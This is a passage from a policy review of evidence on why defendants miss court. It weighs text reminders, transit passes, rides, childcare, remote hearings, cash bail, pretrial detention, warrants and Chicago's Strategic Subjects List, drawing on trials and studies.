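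The largest synthesis, *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance* (Zottola, Crozier and colleagues, 2023), combined 12 studies of 79,255 people and also found that reminders clearly reduce absences, though only modestly. The more rigorous studies generally found smaller effects. Reminders worked whether or not studies included felony cases, but the effect was slightly larger in studies that left them out. The synthesis doesn't support every explanation given here, because it found no sign that results depended on the number of reminders or on whether a study kept people it couldn't contact in the reminder group. However, such comparisons can easily miss a real difference when there are only 12 studies.

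A reasonable planning estimate is a 20 percent reduction for a court with good phone numbers and 10 percent for a court with bad ones. The 20 percent in the invented example was about right.

### Choices in running a program

The potential benefit depends more on how many people get the message than on how it is worded. A 2025 brief by The Pew Charitable Trusts, based on a survey of state court systems, found that 18 states and Washington, D.C., had statewide reminder programs, 19 states had none, and 10 had programs that reached only some courts. Most programs required people to sign up, and enrollment in those states ranged from 2 percent of eligible cases in Pennsylvania to 30 percent in Alaska. New Mexico and Arizona, which enroll people automatically, reached 72 and 90 percent. If texts prevent a fifth of absences among people who get them, and enrolled people are otherwise typical,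 a program prevents 0.4 percent of all absences at 2 percent enrollment and 18 percent at 90 percent enrollment.

Automatic enrollment needs phone numbers. According to Pew, Hawaii and Colorado collect them on the ticket, so reminders can reach people before their first hearing. Courts that ask for numbers at a hearing get them only from people who have already appeared once. In New York, people from neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to give police a number. Fishbane and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers asked less often there or residents trusted them less. A court that relies on police to collect numbers should check for such gaps, because people whose numbers are missing would get no texts but still face warrants if they missed court.

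A reminder texted to a wrong number can tell a stranger about a client's criminal case. In Santa Clara County, 57 of the 2,898 clients assigned to get texts had a number that belonged to somebody else, and the reminders included the client's first name and hearing details. Courts can limit this harm by confirming numbers at each hearing and leaving the charge out of the message.

Courts can mail reminders to people without a phone number. In a separate randomized comparison in Emanuel and Ho's county, postcards cut failures to appear from 24 percent to about 19 percent among defendants with only an address on file. *Stamping Out Missed Court Dates* (2024), by ideas42, a behavioral design organization that helps courts set up reminders, reports that absences in Sacramento County fell from 51 percent to 42.8 percent after the court began mailing letters. This evidence is weaker because it compares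 2023 with 2022, and other things may have changed after the pandemic. The post office returned 41.5 percent of the letters. Among people returning to court in older cases, the letters helped least in the poorest areas, perhaps because addresses there were out of date.

The evidence favors reminders that state the consequences of missing court. A Nebraska postcard trial described by J-PAL tested a plain reminder, which New York's trial did not. Absences fell from 12.6 percent to 9.7 percent with the plain postcard and to 8.3 percent with one that also described the penalties. New York's best messages combined the consequences with a prompt to plan the trip. The effect of length is less clear. In Santa Clara County, 12.3 percent of clients who got a simpler text had warrants, compared with 13.4 percent of those who got a longer one, but the difference could easily be chance. Chohlas-Wood and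 colleagues were running a better comparison of wordings when their paper appeared.

The trial evidence on timing is more limited. The successful text programs sent three rounds of messages, starting one or two weeks ahead, but their trials did not compare that schedule with others. In a New York State trial of phone calls, also in J-PAL's review, absences fell from about 19 percent to 12 percent whether staff called three days ahead, on the court date, or both. Still, a week's notice gives people time to ask for a shift off or a new court date, and an extra text costs almost nothing.

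Courts should also translate the messages. In Santa Clara County, 22 percent of the clients needed Spanish or Vietnamese, and the program sent texts in both languages and recognized replies in them.

The replies may be useful. About half of the clients who were due to get texts confirmed that they would attend, and 2.9 percent of them got a warrant at the first date, compared with 16.8 percent of those who didn't confirm. Confirming may not cause people to attend, since people who intend to come are probably more likely to reply, but the replies predict attendance either way. A court could have a clerk phone the people who haven't replied, which would direct a more expensive response to a group with nearly six times the risk of those who confirmed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did not test such calls. A missing reply can also mean a wrong number, so it would be a poor reason for anything harsher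 than a call.

Running costs are low. In Pew's survey, the states that gave figures had spent between $35,000 and $600,000 to set up a program and between $720 and $70,000 a year to run it. ideas42 estimates that each missed date costs courts, lawyers and police $1,496 and the defendant $1,354, or $2,850 in total. With that figure for L, a 60-cent reminder that cuts the risk by a fifth pays for itself at any risk above about 0.1 percent. The estimate rests partly on conversations with courts, and ideas42 has an interest in the programs' success. But even if the only loss were the judge and staff time for one warrant, which Fishbane and colleagues put at about $21, a 10-cent reminder with the same effect would be worth sending to anyone with a risk above 2.4 percent.

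### The absences that remain

Most of the people who would have missed court without a reminder still missed it with one. In New York, 28 percent of defendants failed to appear even with the best-worded reminder. In Santa Clara County, 17.6 percent of the clients assigned to get texts had at least one warrant by the end of the study. Zottola and colleagues explain that reminders help only people who forget or lack information. They suggest that courts send reminders to everyone and then focus more expensive help on those who need it.

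The man arrested for shoplifting has a score of 6, which implies a risk of about 35 percent. If texts worked as well for him as for the average defendant, his risk would still be 28 percent. The evidence on people who have missed court before is mixed. In Emanuel and Ho's minor traffic cases, the texts worked better for them than for other defendants, but in the warrant cases the difference was not statistically significant.

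A defendant who reads every reminder may still be unable to come to court. Court clerks in the county Emanuel and Ho studied estimated that a hearing could take four hours, including the wait but not the trip. Staff could offer a new date by text, but they couldn't shorten the hearing or protect someone who would lose a job for missing a shift. The court also provided free childcare during hearings, but defendants were unlikely to know about it unless someone told them.

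## Remove the other obstacles to coming to court

In a poll described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *After the Fact Episode 174 Transcript*, 37 percent of people who had missed a hearing said the main reason was that they forgot. A reminder can help with that. The next most common answer was that they couldn't get off work or had other obligations. To help these people, a court has to know what kept them away and whether it can do anything about it.

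### What keeps people away

The Crime and Justice Institute surveyed 432 people arrested for missing court in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a review written for Dane County, Wisconsin, summarizes the results. Forgetting and not knowing about the date were again the most common reasons, followed by lack of transport and not understanding the process. About half of the respondents agreed at least somewhat that it was hard to find transport, and about half of those with jobs had trouble getting time off. Among people with dependents, 68 percent had trouble finding care for them. Only 20 percent agreed strongly about transport, and 16 percent about care.

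*Understanding Court Absence and Reframing "Failure to Appear"* (Magnuson, Dezember and colleagues, 2023) analyzed interviews with 50 people in Lake County, Illinois, who had gone to jail for missing court. Sixty-eight percent described demands such as work, caregiving, illness or the search for housing. Fifty-four percent described problems with transport, which was the most common single obstacle, or with the technology for remote hearings. Twenty-eight percent described fear or bad experiences with the court.

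For 28 percent, going to court that day would have put their income, food or shelter at risk. A homeless man said that his shelter dropped residents at a library and told them to stay until 2:30 p.m. If he had left for court, he could have lost his bed for the night. Another man was running very late and stayed away because he expected the judge to jail him for lateness.

Reports from other places also mention housing and fear. Currin describes a San Francisco study of 3,699 supervised cases in which people with unstable housing were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss a hearing as others. ideas42's *Stopping the Blame Game* (2023) reports that some defendants in Harris County, Texas, fear jail or expect unfair treatment, even from their own lawyers.

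A state may also suspend a person's driver's license for missing court. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *NC Court Appearance Project Report* (2022) found that failures to appear prevented one in ten North Carolinians from driving. Someone who missed court because they had no ride will probably find the next hearing harder to reach without a license.

These accounts have two weaknesses. Investigators from the public defender's office conducted 46 of the 50 Lake County interviews in jail, with people who had reason to give a sympathetic explanation. Both the interviews and the two-county survey reached only people the police had found, so they left out anyone who had fled successfully.

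### Flight and ordinary absence

Lawyers often call the risk of a missed court date "flight risk", which suggests that the defendant will flee. Gouldin, in *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), limits "true flight" to defendants who leave the jurisdiction and calls the rest "local" nonappearance. Gouldin sorts local absences by how persistent and willful they are, how well they respond to intervention, and how much they cost. For example, someone who stays in town but hides from the court is more persistent and willful than someone who misses one hearing because a bus broke down.

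True flight seems to be rare. Few of the released defendants in the 2009 data were still missing at the end of the year, and some of those had probably not left the area. In the Crime and Justice Institute's survey, deliberate avoidance was among the least common reasons for missing court, though people with more serious charges reported it more often. Magnuson and colleagues found only one account in 50 that came close to willful absence. In that case, a man stayed away to earn money and care for his family after the judge refused to move his hearing.

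A failure-to-appear score merges all of these causes. Two defendants might each have a 35 percent risk of missing court, one because of an unreliable car and the other because of a plan to leave the country. A free ride might remove most of the first defendant's risk and none of the second's. In the formula for choosing a response, *e* is therefore an average over people with different problems, and it can be low even when the response works well for a few of them. The law often merges the causes too. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes*, only three states treat defendants differently depending on whether they left the state.

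Magnuson and colleagues object to separating willful from unwillful absence because they fear courts would then punish people who chose food or shelter over a hearing. The man at the library chose to miss court, and a judge who looked only at willfulness might treat him like someone in hiding. But a later hearing could have solved his problem. A court choosing a response therefore needs to know whether an intervention could prevent the absence more than whether the absence was deliberate.

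### Free public transport in Seattle

Paying people's fare to court seems an obvious remedy if about half of those who miss court have trouble getting there. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomized trial of this idea. The trial took place at Seattle Municipal Court, which handles misdemeanors and is downtown, near bus and light rail lines.

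The participants were clients of the King County public defender who had seen a judge while in custody and were about to be released. On randomly chosen days, jail staff put a transit card with the belongings of every eligible defendant. On the other days they gave out no cards, and the researchers used court records to identify defendants who would have qualified.

From July to November 2019, each card held $15. Half the recipients used this up within 22 days, but the first pretrial hearing came an average of 27 days after release. The researchers therefore switched to a pass for two to three months of free travel, long enough to cover nearly everyone's first hearing.

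The pandemic ended enrollment in March 2020. According to their 2021 working paper on the same trial, Brough and colleagues had enrolled 541 of a planned 4,000 defendants by then, and could analyze only the 468 whose hearings were due before the courts were disrupted. The table gives the main results, with differences adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and approximate intervals.

| Outcome | No card | Card | Difference in points | 95% interval |
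|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed first pretrial hearing, either card | 42% | 47% | +3.5 | −6 to +13 |
| Missed first pretrial hearing, $15 card | 38% | 45% | +5.9 | −5 to +17 |
| Missed first pretrial hearing, free pass | 49% | 49% | −0.5 | −15 to +15 |
| Any absence that led to a warrant, either card | 40% | 51% | +10.1 | +1 to +20 |

The increase in warrants is statistically significant, but it is hard to see how free bus travel could have caused it. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the researchers made twelve such comparisons and only this one was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

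The trial's results for both cards together make a reduction of more than 6 points unlikely. Six points is about a seventh of the starting rate, less than the one-fifth reduction that a good reminder program achieves. But half of this group got the $15 card, which was often empty by the day of the hearing, so the combined result is a poor test of free travel to court. The result for the pass alone is much less precise, and is compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction, nearly a third of the starting rate, to an equally large increase.

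Brough and colleagues conclude that transport subsidies alone do not produce large improvements. They may well be right, but the results for the pass are too imprecise to show it.

A card cost about $50 on average and a pass about $75, mostly in fares the transit agency gave up. Even at the favorable end of the intervals, preventing one missed date would cost at least $900 in cards or $500 in passes. The New York text messages cost less than $13 per missed date prevented.

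Whether the pass is worth buying depends on which losses the court counts. Brough and colleagues use $454 as the cost to the court, in staff time, of a missed date. If the court counts only that, a $75 pass would have to prevent more than 16 absences per 100 people to recover its price, which is unlikely given the trial's results. ideas42 estimates the cost of a missed date at $2,850, including the defendant's losses. At that figure, preventing 3 absences per 100 people would more than cover the price, but the trial was far too small to show whether the pass prevents that many.

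### Why a common obstacle may be hard to remove

Free travel might achieve little even if transport is a widespread problem, because the fare may be the smallest part of that problem. Low-income riders in Seattle could already travel for $1.50, and the card did not make the trip shorter. A free pass would not have been enough for one man in Lake County, who told his interviewer that a judge had ordered him at about 2 p.m. to report in person by 4 p.m., when the bus journey would take three hours.

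Many people also have more than one obstacle. In the Crime and Justice Institute's survey, 79 percent of respondents gave at least two reasons for missing court. Suppose that half of all absentees have a transport problem, that 79 percent of those with a transport problem also have another, and that any one problem is enough to keep a person away. Solving the transport problem would then bring only the other 21 percent to court, about a tenth of all absentees. In Seattle, this would have cut the rate from 42 percent to about 38 percent, a change the trial could easily have failed to detect.

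This calculation may be too pessimistic, because someone with two moderate problems might get to court if one of them were solved. But it explains how half of absentees can truthfully report an obstacle even though removing it prevents only a tenth of absences. It also suggests combining several kinds of help, which the Seattle trial did not do.

### Free rides in Massachusetts, Minneapolis and Tulsa

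A door-to-door ride solves more of the problem of getting to court than a bus pass does. Greiner and Stubenberg (2020), in *Ride Sharing App FTA Study*, registered a randomized pilot of such rides at courthouses in Cambridge and Malden, Massachusetts. They planned to recruit 800 low-income defendants without a car and offer half of them two free rides to use for any hearing in the first six months. A defendant would phone the probation office on the morning of the hearing, and a staff member would order the car.

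The pilot was due to start in January 2021, but no results appear to be public, and it is unclear whether it ever ran. The registry entry, dated November 2020, still describes the study as in development. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* contains only the plan, although its title sounds like a finding.

Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, ran a ride program called Court Ride. McCoy, Gulaid and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance*, report that it provided 1,079 rides to about 551 public defender clients between February 2019 and March 2020. About three-quarters of the rides were to court, and most of the others were to case-related appointments.

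The program had serious practical problems. Its software came from a company that arranged rides to medical appointments, and it could book rides only one week ahead, later two, though hearings were often months away. The court would not share names and phone numbers, so the public defender's staff had to enter each ride by hand. Users canceled 46 percent of rides, for reasons nobody recorded, and only 41 percent of rides delivered the passenger. Clients without phones could not use the service, though one lawyer said they needed rides most.

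Only 34 of 112 public defenders answered a survey about Court Ride. Of those, 78 percent agreed that it had reduced missed dates among their clients, but most said that only a few of their clients had used it. The county also had no comparison group, and some of the riders would certainly have come anyway. One local official said that people usually find a ride to court because they know they will be arrested otherwise, but are less likely to find one for a psychological evaluation or a probation meeting. If that is right, the rides may increase attendance at those appointments more than at hearings.

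In Tulsa County, Oklahoma, public defender clients got text reminders of their court dates and could reply to ask for help. A case manager in the public defender's office arranged a ride, a bus token or a gas card, or referred the client to other services. Only about 9 percent of enrolled clients said they had a way to get to court, and demand for transport exceeded what the office could provide.

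In the program's first year, clients failed to appear in about 9 percent of the cases whose court date had passed. One person involved recalled that half of clients had missed court before the program, but the county had no record of the earlier rate. Even with that record, it would be impossible to separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of the rides. McCoy and colleagues also report that clients attended in 47 percent of these cases and that the court excused them in another 44 percent. The failure rate may therefore be low in large part because the court was willing to excuse absences, which costs less than providing rides.

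### Childcare

Surveys suggest that the need for childcare is widespread. Of the survey respondents with dependents, 68 percent had trouble finding care. In Lake County, 60 percent of the people interviewed were the main caregiver at home, and in Tulsa, 32 percent of enrolled clients listed childcare as a need.

Few programs do much to help defendants with childcare. Tulsa's case manager could help clients find it, and the county that Emanuel and Ho studied offered it free during hearings. No study appears to have measured whether help with childcare makes defendants more likely to come to court.

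A playroom at the courthouse may have only a limited effect, judging by the Lake County interviews. One caregiver had a wife recovering from eye surgery as well as an autistic son. Another parent stayed away for fear of going to jail and leaving the children without care, and an hour of supervision would not have resolved that. But a playroom would help a parent whose only problem is finding someone to watch a toddler during the hearing, and a court that already has a playroom can mention it in its reminders at almost no cost.

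### Hearings that are easier to attend

A court can also change the hearing instead of helping the defendant get to it. One woman in Lake County had no driver's license and depended on her parents for rides. She told the judge she could come by 3 p.m., after they finished work. The judge said this was too late and issued a warrant. Giving her a later time slot would have taken the court little effort.

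Some courts let defendants choose their own court dates. McAuliffe and French (2024) report in *2 Ways To Boost Court Flexibility, Improve Appearance Rates* that 98 percent of people who picked their own arraignment date in Salt Lake City's Justice Court appeared. The figure is anecdotal, and people who make the effort to book a date are probably more likely than others to keep it. Emanuel and Ho's trial, which is better evidence, found that help with rescheduling prevented no more absences than reminders alone.

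Walk-in dockets let people see a judge without an appointment, often to clear a warrant after a missed date. Kansas City's municipal court let people book a time online and promised on its website not to arrest them on those warrants if they came. The promise addresses the fear of arrest, which reminders and rides don't. McAuliffe and French report that walk-ins in the first three months of 2024 were 50 percent above the quarterly average for 2023. Both work for ideas42, which promotes such changes, and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. The count also includes people who came back after missing a date, so it doesn't show that anyone missed fewer hearings.

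Courts can give people a similar chance to return before issuing a warrant. *The Court Appearance Project* (Rex, 2022) describes an option for judges in two North Carolina counties to hold an arrest order for two business days so that the defendant can come in and resolve the missed court date.

Remote hearings remove the need to travel to court. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Strategies to Improve People's Appearance in Court* (2023) recommends them to address both transport problems and work conflicts. In Lake County, 62 percent of the people interviewed preferred video hearings, including nearly all of those who had missed court because of transport problems.

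Video hearings also create new ways to miss court. One woman logged on but could not find her name on any of the court's video calls, gave up, and got a warrant. Another's phone broke, and others had no internet access or no working password. About a quarter of the interviewees preferred to come in person, and some thought judges were kinder to people who did. The researchers did not interview judges, so they couldn't check this. If it is true, defendants who choose video may get worse outcomes. Data on how video hearings affect failure-to-appear rates are "still elusive", according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Online Courts Show Promise but Little National FTA Data*.

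The simplest change is to require fewer appearances. After the pandemic began, Seattle allowed lawyers to attend some hearings in their clients' place, which is one reason Brough and colleagues could not restart their trial. In North Carolina, defendants missed court twice as often in misdemeanor cases that took six months as in those that took three. Some of this difference must arise because missing a date delays the case. Still, every extra hearing is another chance to miss one, and many hearings achieve little even when the defendant comes. Currin cites a ten-year study of Philadelphia in which a witness, police officer, lawyer or other necessary person failed to appear in 53 percent of cases, while defendants failed to appear in 19 percent.

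### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they affect missed court dates, regardless of the size of the effect. A measure that removes a common obstacle ranks high only if there is evidence that it works, which the surveys cannot provide.

| Measure | Evidence that the obstacle is common | Evidence that removing it prevents absences |
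|---|---|---|
| Lawyer attends instead | Many cases need several hearings | Certain by definition for the hearings covered |
| Easier rescheduling | Half of workers surveyed had trouble getting time off | Large randomized trial, no gain beyond reminders |
| Free public transport | Half of people surveyed had trouble with transport | Small randomized trial, no effect found but a useful one possible |
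| Walk-in dockets | Fear of arrest in several sets of interviews | Before-and-after count of visits in one city |
| Free rides | Same as for public transport | Usage records and lawyers' opinions |
| Remote hearings | Same as for public transport and work | Defendants' preferences |
| Childcare | Two-thirds of people surveyed with dependents had trouble finding care | None |

A court can let a lawyer handle a routine hearing or move a hearing to 3 p.m. without testing the change first, because these changes cost little and are easy to reverse. Rides and childcare cost more and could take money from something that works better, so a court has more reason to try them on a small scale first and measure the results.

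Nobody has shown that rides or childcare halve the risk of a missed date. The invented example assumed that support does this, at a cost of 200. If support cut the risk by only 20 percent, it would cost 200 times as much as a reminder and achieve no more, and the threshold for detention would fall from 76 percent back to about 50 percent.

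## Count the harm done by warrants, bail and detention

The 50 percent threshold for detention in the invented example depends on two guesses: that detention costs 4,000 and that it removes all of the risk. Evidence from Philadelphia and Miami suggests that the real cost is far higher and the benefit smaller. Cash bail is nominally a milder response, but it seems to do little to improve court attendance among people who can pay it.

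### Cash bail in Philadelphia

Cash bail can prevent a missed court date in two ways. A defendant who pays has money to lose by staying away, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, isolated the first effect by studying a reform that changed the terms of release without changing how many people were in jail.

In February 2018, Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that prosecutors would stop asking for cash bail when the most serious charge was one of 25 offenses. These included drug possession, theft and burglary of an empty building, and covered about two-thirds of the city's cases. The magistrates who set bail could ignore the new policy. Ouss and Stevenson studied 22,589 cases from the six months before the announcement and the five months after it. They measured the change in eligible cases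 and subtracted the change in ineligible ones, such as robbery, to remove trends common to both. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform, as they roughly had before it.

The share of eligible defendants released without conditions rose by 11 percentage points, from 51 percent, but the share who spent at least three nights in jail did not fall. Most of the people who benefited would have got out anyway, by paying a deposit of $500 or less, accepting supervision, or agreeing to owe money if they missed court.

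Missed court dates did not rise either. The estimated change was a fall of 0.8 percentage points from a rate of 25 percent, and Ouss and Stevenson could rule out an increase of more than 0.9 points. But these figures are averages over all eligible defendants, and only about one in nine got easier terms. For the people whose terms changed, the data rule out only an increase of more than about 9 points, or about 4 points in a more precise analysis that uses differences between magistrates. If a quarter of these people missed court under the old terms, a 4-point increase would mean that those terms had cut the risk by about 14 percent, and a 9-point increase would mean about 26 percent. Even on these generous assumptions, low bail and supervision together reduce missed court dates about as much as a text message reminder does.

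For offenses where magistrates had relied on cash bail and rarely used supervision, Ouss and Stevenson put the limit on how much dropping bail could raise absences from court at only one or two points. This result deserves less weight because it rests on an estimate that dropping bail cut absences by 19 points, when only 20 percent of such defendants missed court to begin with. Chance has probably pushed both the estimate and the limit down.

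The defendant bears most of the cost of bail. In eligible cases where magistrates required a deposit on bail below $5,000, bail averaged $3,750, which meant a deposit of $375. At the time, Philadelphia kept 30 percent of the deposit, or about $113, even if the defendant came to every hearing. Three-quarters of eligible defendants were poor enough to qualify for a public defender.

Ouss and Stevenson suggest several reasons why the money made so little difference. Some people come to court because they were told to, and others miss it by mistake. The threat of a warrant may already be enough for anyone who responds to threats. Philadelphia kept issuing warrants, so the reform shows only what low bail adds to a warrant. A court that stopped using both could not rely on this result.

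It is also unclear how far a court could extend the reform. Magistrates still set monetary bail for 30 percent of eligible defendants, and these may be the people for whom bail matters most. Some evidence suggests the reform could have gone further. The strictest of the six magistrates increased releases without conditions by 30 percentage points and the most lenient by 6, with no detectable rise in missed court dates for either. But the reform hardly affected bail above $5,000, so we can infer little from it about large sums.

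Bail bondsmen, who post bail for a fee, are another reason for caution. They often remind their clients of court dates and pursue those who disappear. Ouss and Stevenson cite a 2004 study by Helland and Tabarrok, who found that felony defendants released through a bondsman missed court less often than similar defendants released on a promise to appear. The study matched defendants on recorded characteristics, and judges may have known other things about them. Still, bondsmen are less common in Philadelphia than elsewhere, so court attendance could fall in a place that relies on them more if it releases more people without money bail.

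### What detention prevents and what it causes

Judges tend to detain people they consider guilty or likely to flee, so directly comparing detained and released defendants is misleading. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using differences in how often judges released defendants. They linked court and tax records for 421,065 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Philadelphia's bail judges rotated through morning, afternoon and night shifts, so a defendant got whichever judge was on duty. Across the two counties, the most lenient judge was 33 percentage points more likely than the strictest to release a defendant within three days.

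Suppose a lenient judge releases 10 more defendants per 100 than a strict one, and the lenient judge's defendants end up with 1.4 fewer convictions per 100. If the two judges see similar defendants and affect convictions only through the release decision, then releasing those 10 people prevented 1.4 convictions, lowering their chance of conviction by an average of 14 percentage points. The second condition is plausible here because other judges, assigned separately, handled the trial and the sentence.

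The estimates describe only the 13 percent of defendants whose release depended on which judge they got. They do not apply to the 36 percent whom every judge would have detained, some of whom may be far more dangerous or more likely to flee.

The table shows the effect of release within three days. The intervals are approximate, and the first two rows cover only Philadelphia.

| Outcome | Rate among detained | Effect of release, in points | 95% interval |
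|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed court | 12.1% | +15.6 | +7 to +25 |
| Fled the jurisdiction | 0.2% | +0.5 | −0.3 to +1.3 |
| Pleaded guilty | 44.1% | −10.8 | −21 to −1 |
| Convicted, by plea or trial | 57.8% | −14.0 | −22 to −6 |
| Arrested again before the case ended | 15.5% | +18.9 | +11 to +27 |
| Arrested again after the case ended | 34.3% | −12.1 | −23 to −1 |
| Arrested again within two years | 46.2% | +1.5 | −11 to +14 |
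| Had a formal job three to four years later | 37.8% | +9.4 | −2 to +21 |

Detention clearly prevents missed court dates while it lasts. But "detained" here means held for at least three days, and many of these defendants were released before their cases ended, so some still missed court. If the 12.1 percent rate also holds for the defendants whom judges disagreed about, their risk of missing court is about 28 percent with early release and 12 percent with detention, so detention of this kind removes a little over half of the risk.

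If judges detain 100 of these defendants, about 16 fewer miss court. About 14 more end up with a conviction, mostly because they plead guilty, and about 9 fewer have a formal job three to four years later. Detention doesn't change whether the other 84 come to court, but it exposes them to the same harms.

Dobbie and colleagues think detention weakens defendants' position in plea bargaining. A detained person charged with a minor offense can often go home by pleading guilty in exchange for a sentence of time already served. This would explain why release reduced convictions but had no clear effect on incarceration after the case. *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that people who could not post bail were 34 percent more likely to be found guilty. Some of the extra convictions are probably of guilty people who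 would otherwise have avoided conviction, which a prosecutor might count as a benefit. But innocent people in detention have the same reason to plead guilty, so a plea that depends on whether the defendant is in jail is poor evidence of guilt.

Detention prevents arrests while the case is open but seems to cause more afterward, and its effects on crime roughly cancel out. The interval for the two-year total is wide, so a moderate net effect in either direction is possible.

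The loss of work seems to come from the conviction more than from the days in jail. Only 16 percent of people who had a job before their arrest were with the same employer a year later, and release did not raise that share. By the third and fourth years, the entire employment gain from release was among people who were not convicted in the case. The employment estimate is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

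Dobbie and colleagues add up the costs of jail, of catching people who miss court and of later crime, along with the effects on defendants' income. They estimate a net benefit of $55,143 to $99,124 for each additional defendant released. Because release adds only 0.156 missed court dates per person, each missed date would have to cost over $350,000 more than they assumed for detention to break even. ideas42 estimated the full cost of a missed date at $2,850. Much of the benefit depends on the uncertain employment effects, and the total leaves out any deterrent effect of detention on people who have not been arrested. Even so, the estimate could be several times too high and releasing these defendants would still have a net benefit.

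In the invented example, a missed court date costs 10,000. If that figure is in dollars and detention costs even $13,800, about a quarter of the lower estimate, jailing a defendant who is certain to miss court would cost more than the missed date.

### Supervision and electronic monitors

Supervision and electronic monitoring are less severe than jail, but either city's records contain little evidence that they improve court attendance. In Philadelphia, supervised release could include weekly meetings, drug tests and limits on travel. After Krasner's announcement, magistrates used it much less for drug and property offenses, while their use of cash bail for those offenses hardly changed. Missed court dates rose by about 1 percentage point, with an interval from a 1.4-point fall to a 3.3-point rise. Only about one in ten of these defendants got easier terms, so the result is compatible with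 supervision preventing anywhere from 0 to 33 absences per 100 people supervised.

Dobbie and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the effects of unconditional release, release with nonmonetary conditions and release on bail. They could not tell which released defendants wore a monitor and which only had to report to an officer, so their comparison cannot show whether a monitor helps.

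The value of an electronic monitor depends heavily on what it replaces. It could spare someone who would otherwise be in jail much of the pressure to plead guilty, but if that person would otherwise have been released on a promise to return to court, it adds restrictions and possible violations, a form of net-widening. A location signal can help police find a defendant who has fled, but it doesn't help one without childcare get to court.

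### Warrants

A bench warrant follows a missed court date, but it still involves a prediction that the defendant will not return without an arrest. This prediction must often be wrong, since most people who miss a date are back before the end of the year, though police bring in some of them. The harm falls mainly on the defendant, and the contrast between Santa Clara County and the county Emanuel and Ho studied suggests that it depends on how actively police enforce warrants.

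In *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates*, Stotler (2025), who works for ideas42, recommends that courts message people after a missed date to explain how to resolve it and avoid or clear a warrant. The message would include a promise like Kansas City's not to arrest people for the absence. It costs about as much as a reminder and doesn't expose people to arrest when they would have come back on their own.

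The threat of a warrant may still be useful, since reminders that mention the penalties seem to work best. A court can keep the threat but give people time to return before anyone carries it out.

### Chicago's list of people at risk of being shot

Police can also respond to a prediction in ways that do little to prevent the predicted event. In 2013, the Chicago Police Department began using a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version of the model, built at the Illinois Institute of Technology, predicted who would become a homicide victim. For each person, it counted the homicide victims who had previously been arrested with that person or with one of that person's co-arrestees.

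*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. The department gave the list to its district commanders with almost no guidance on what to do with it. In most districts, officers contacted the people on the list, either at home or when they came across them. One of the 22 districts sent its commander and a nonprofit worker to warn people of the danger they were in. The researchers observed 48 presentations to senior police, and more than two-thirds of the presenters never mentioned the list.

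Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with a matched group who had similar arrest records and social ties. Over the next year, people on the list were 39 percent more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police. The difference between the two groups in the likelihood of being shot or killed was not statistically significant. People on the list were about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this result is based on nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group.

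The police told the researchers that they used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. If so, the extra arrests may mean that detectives solved more crimes. Saunders and colleagues find this explanation plausible and saw no convincing sign that the program had caused more shootings. Their data cannot show whether the explanation is correct, because four of the nine arrest records lacked the date of the shooting. An arrest also does not prove guilt, and detectives who start with a list of names will tend to arrest people on it. This exposes everyone listed to arrest, including those who were only at risk of becoming victims.

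The study was too small to detect a modest reduction in deaths. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so even perfect protection for everyone listed would have prevented fewer than 1 percent of the killings. The department and the model's developers later changed the model and began showing officers each person's risk factors to help them choose a response. According to the developers, 29 percent of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

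A 0.7 percent chance of being killed within a year is more than 200 times the risk of an average Chicago resident, but it also means that over 99 percent of the people listed were not killed. This level of precision could justify offering them help, but treating them as standing suspects is much harder to justify.

### When a court still needs restrictive responses

The formula can favor detention for a defendant who plans to flee, because the risk is high, the loss is large and milder responses barely reduce the risk. Such people are rare among defendants whom judges disagree about. Early release raised the share who fled Philadelphia by an estimated half a percentage point, and the true effect could be zero.

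Danger to others is a more common reason to detain someone, and the rise in arrests before the case ends shows that release can cause harm. Judges also have a personal reason to worry about releasing someone dangerous. Ouss and Stevenson describe a man in Wisconsin who was released on $1,000 bond and then drove into a parade, killing six people. The case became national news, and the court reassigned the commissioner who had set the bond.

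Courts should make separate decisions about danger and the risk of missing court, because the two risks often involve different people. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* summarizes a study of New York cases, which found that violent felony cases had the lowest rate of missed court dates, 10 points below misdemeanor cases. Judges may have released only the more reliable people facing violent charges, which would lower that rate. Still, a court that sets higher bail for more serious charges should not assume it is targeting the people most likely to miss court.

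In August 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14342, which threatens places that have abolished cash bail with the loss of federal money. Defenders of cash bail say that it brings people back to court, but Stotler replies that there is little evidence for this. Philadelphia's results support Stotler when bail is low and defendants can pay it. Defendants who can't pay are detained, which does prevent absences.

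In the months after the order, the California news site Davis Vanguard published *New Data Undercuts Claims Behind Expanding Pretrial Detention* (2025), which describes a national push to roll back bail reform. In Yolo County, District Attorney Jeff Reisig has cited a study in which people released under zero-bail rules during the pandemic committed new offenses at higher rates. The site's reporters object that the study used a small sample, counted minor and serious rearrests alike, and didn't account for the pandemic. The article's headline figure, a 92 percent return rate without cash bail, is also weak evidence because it doesn't show how many people would have returned with bail.

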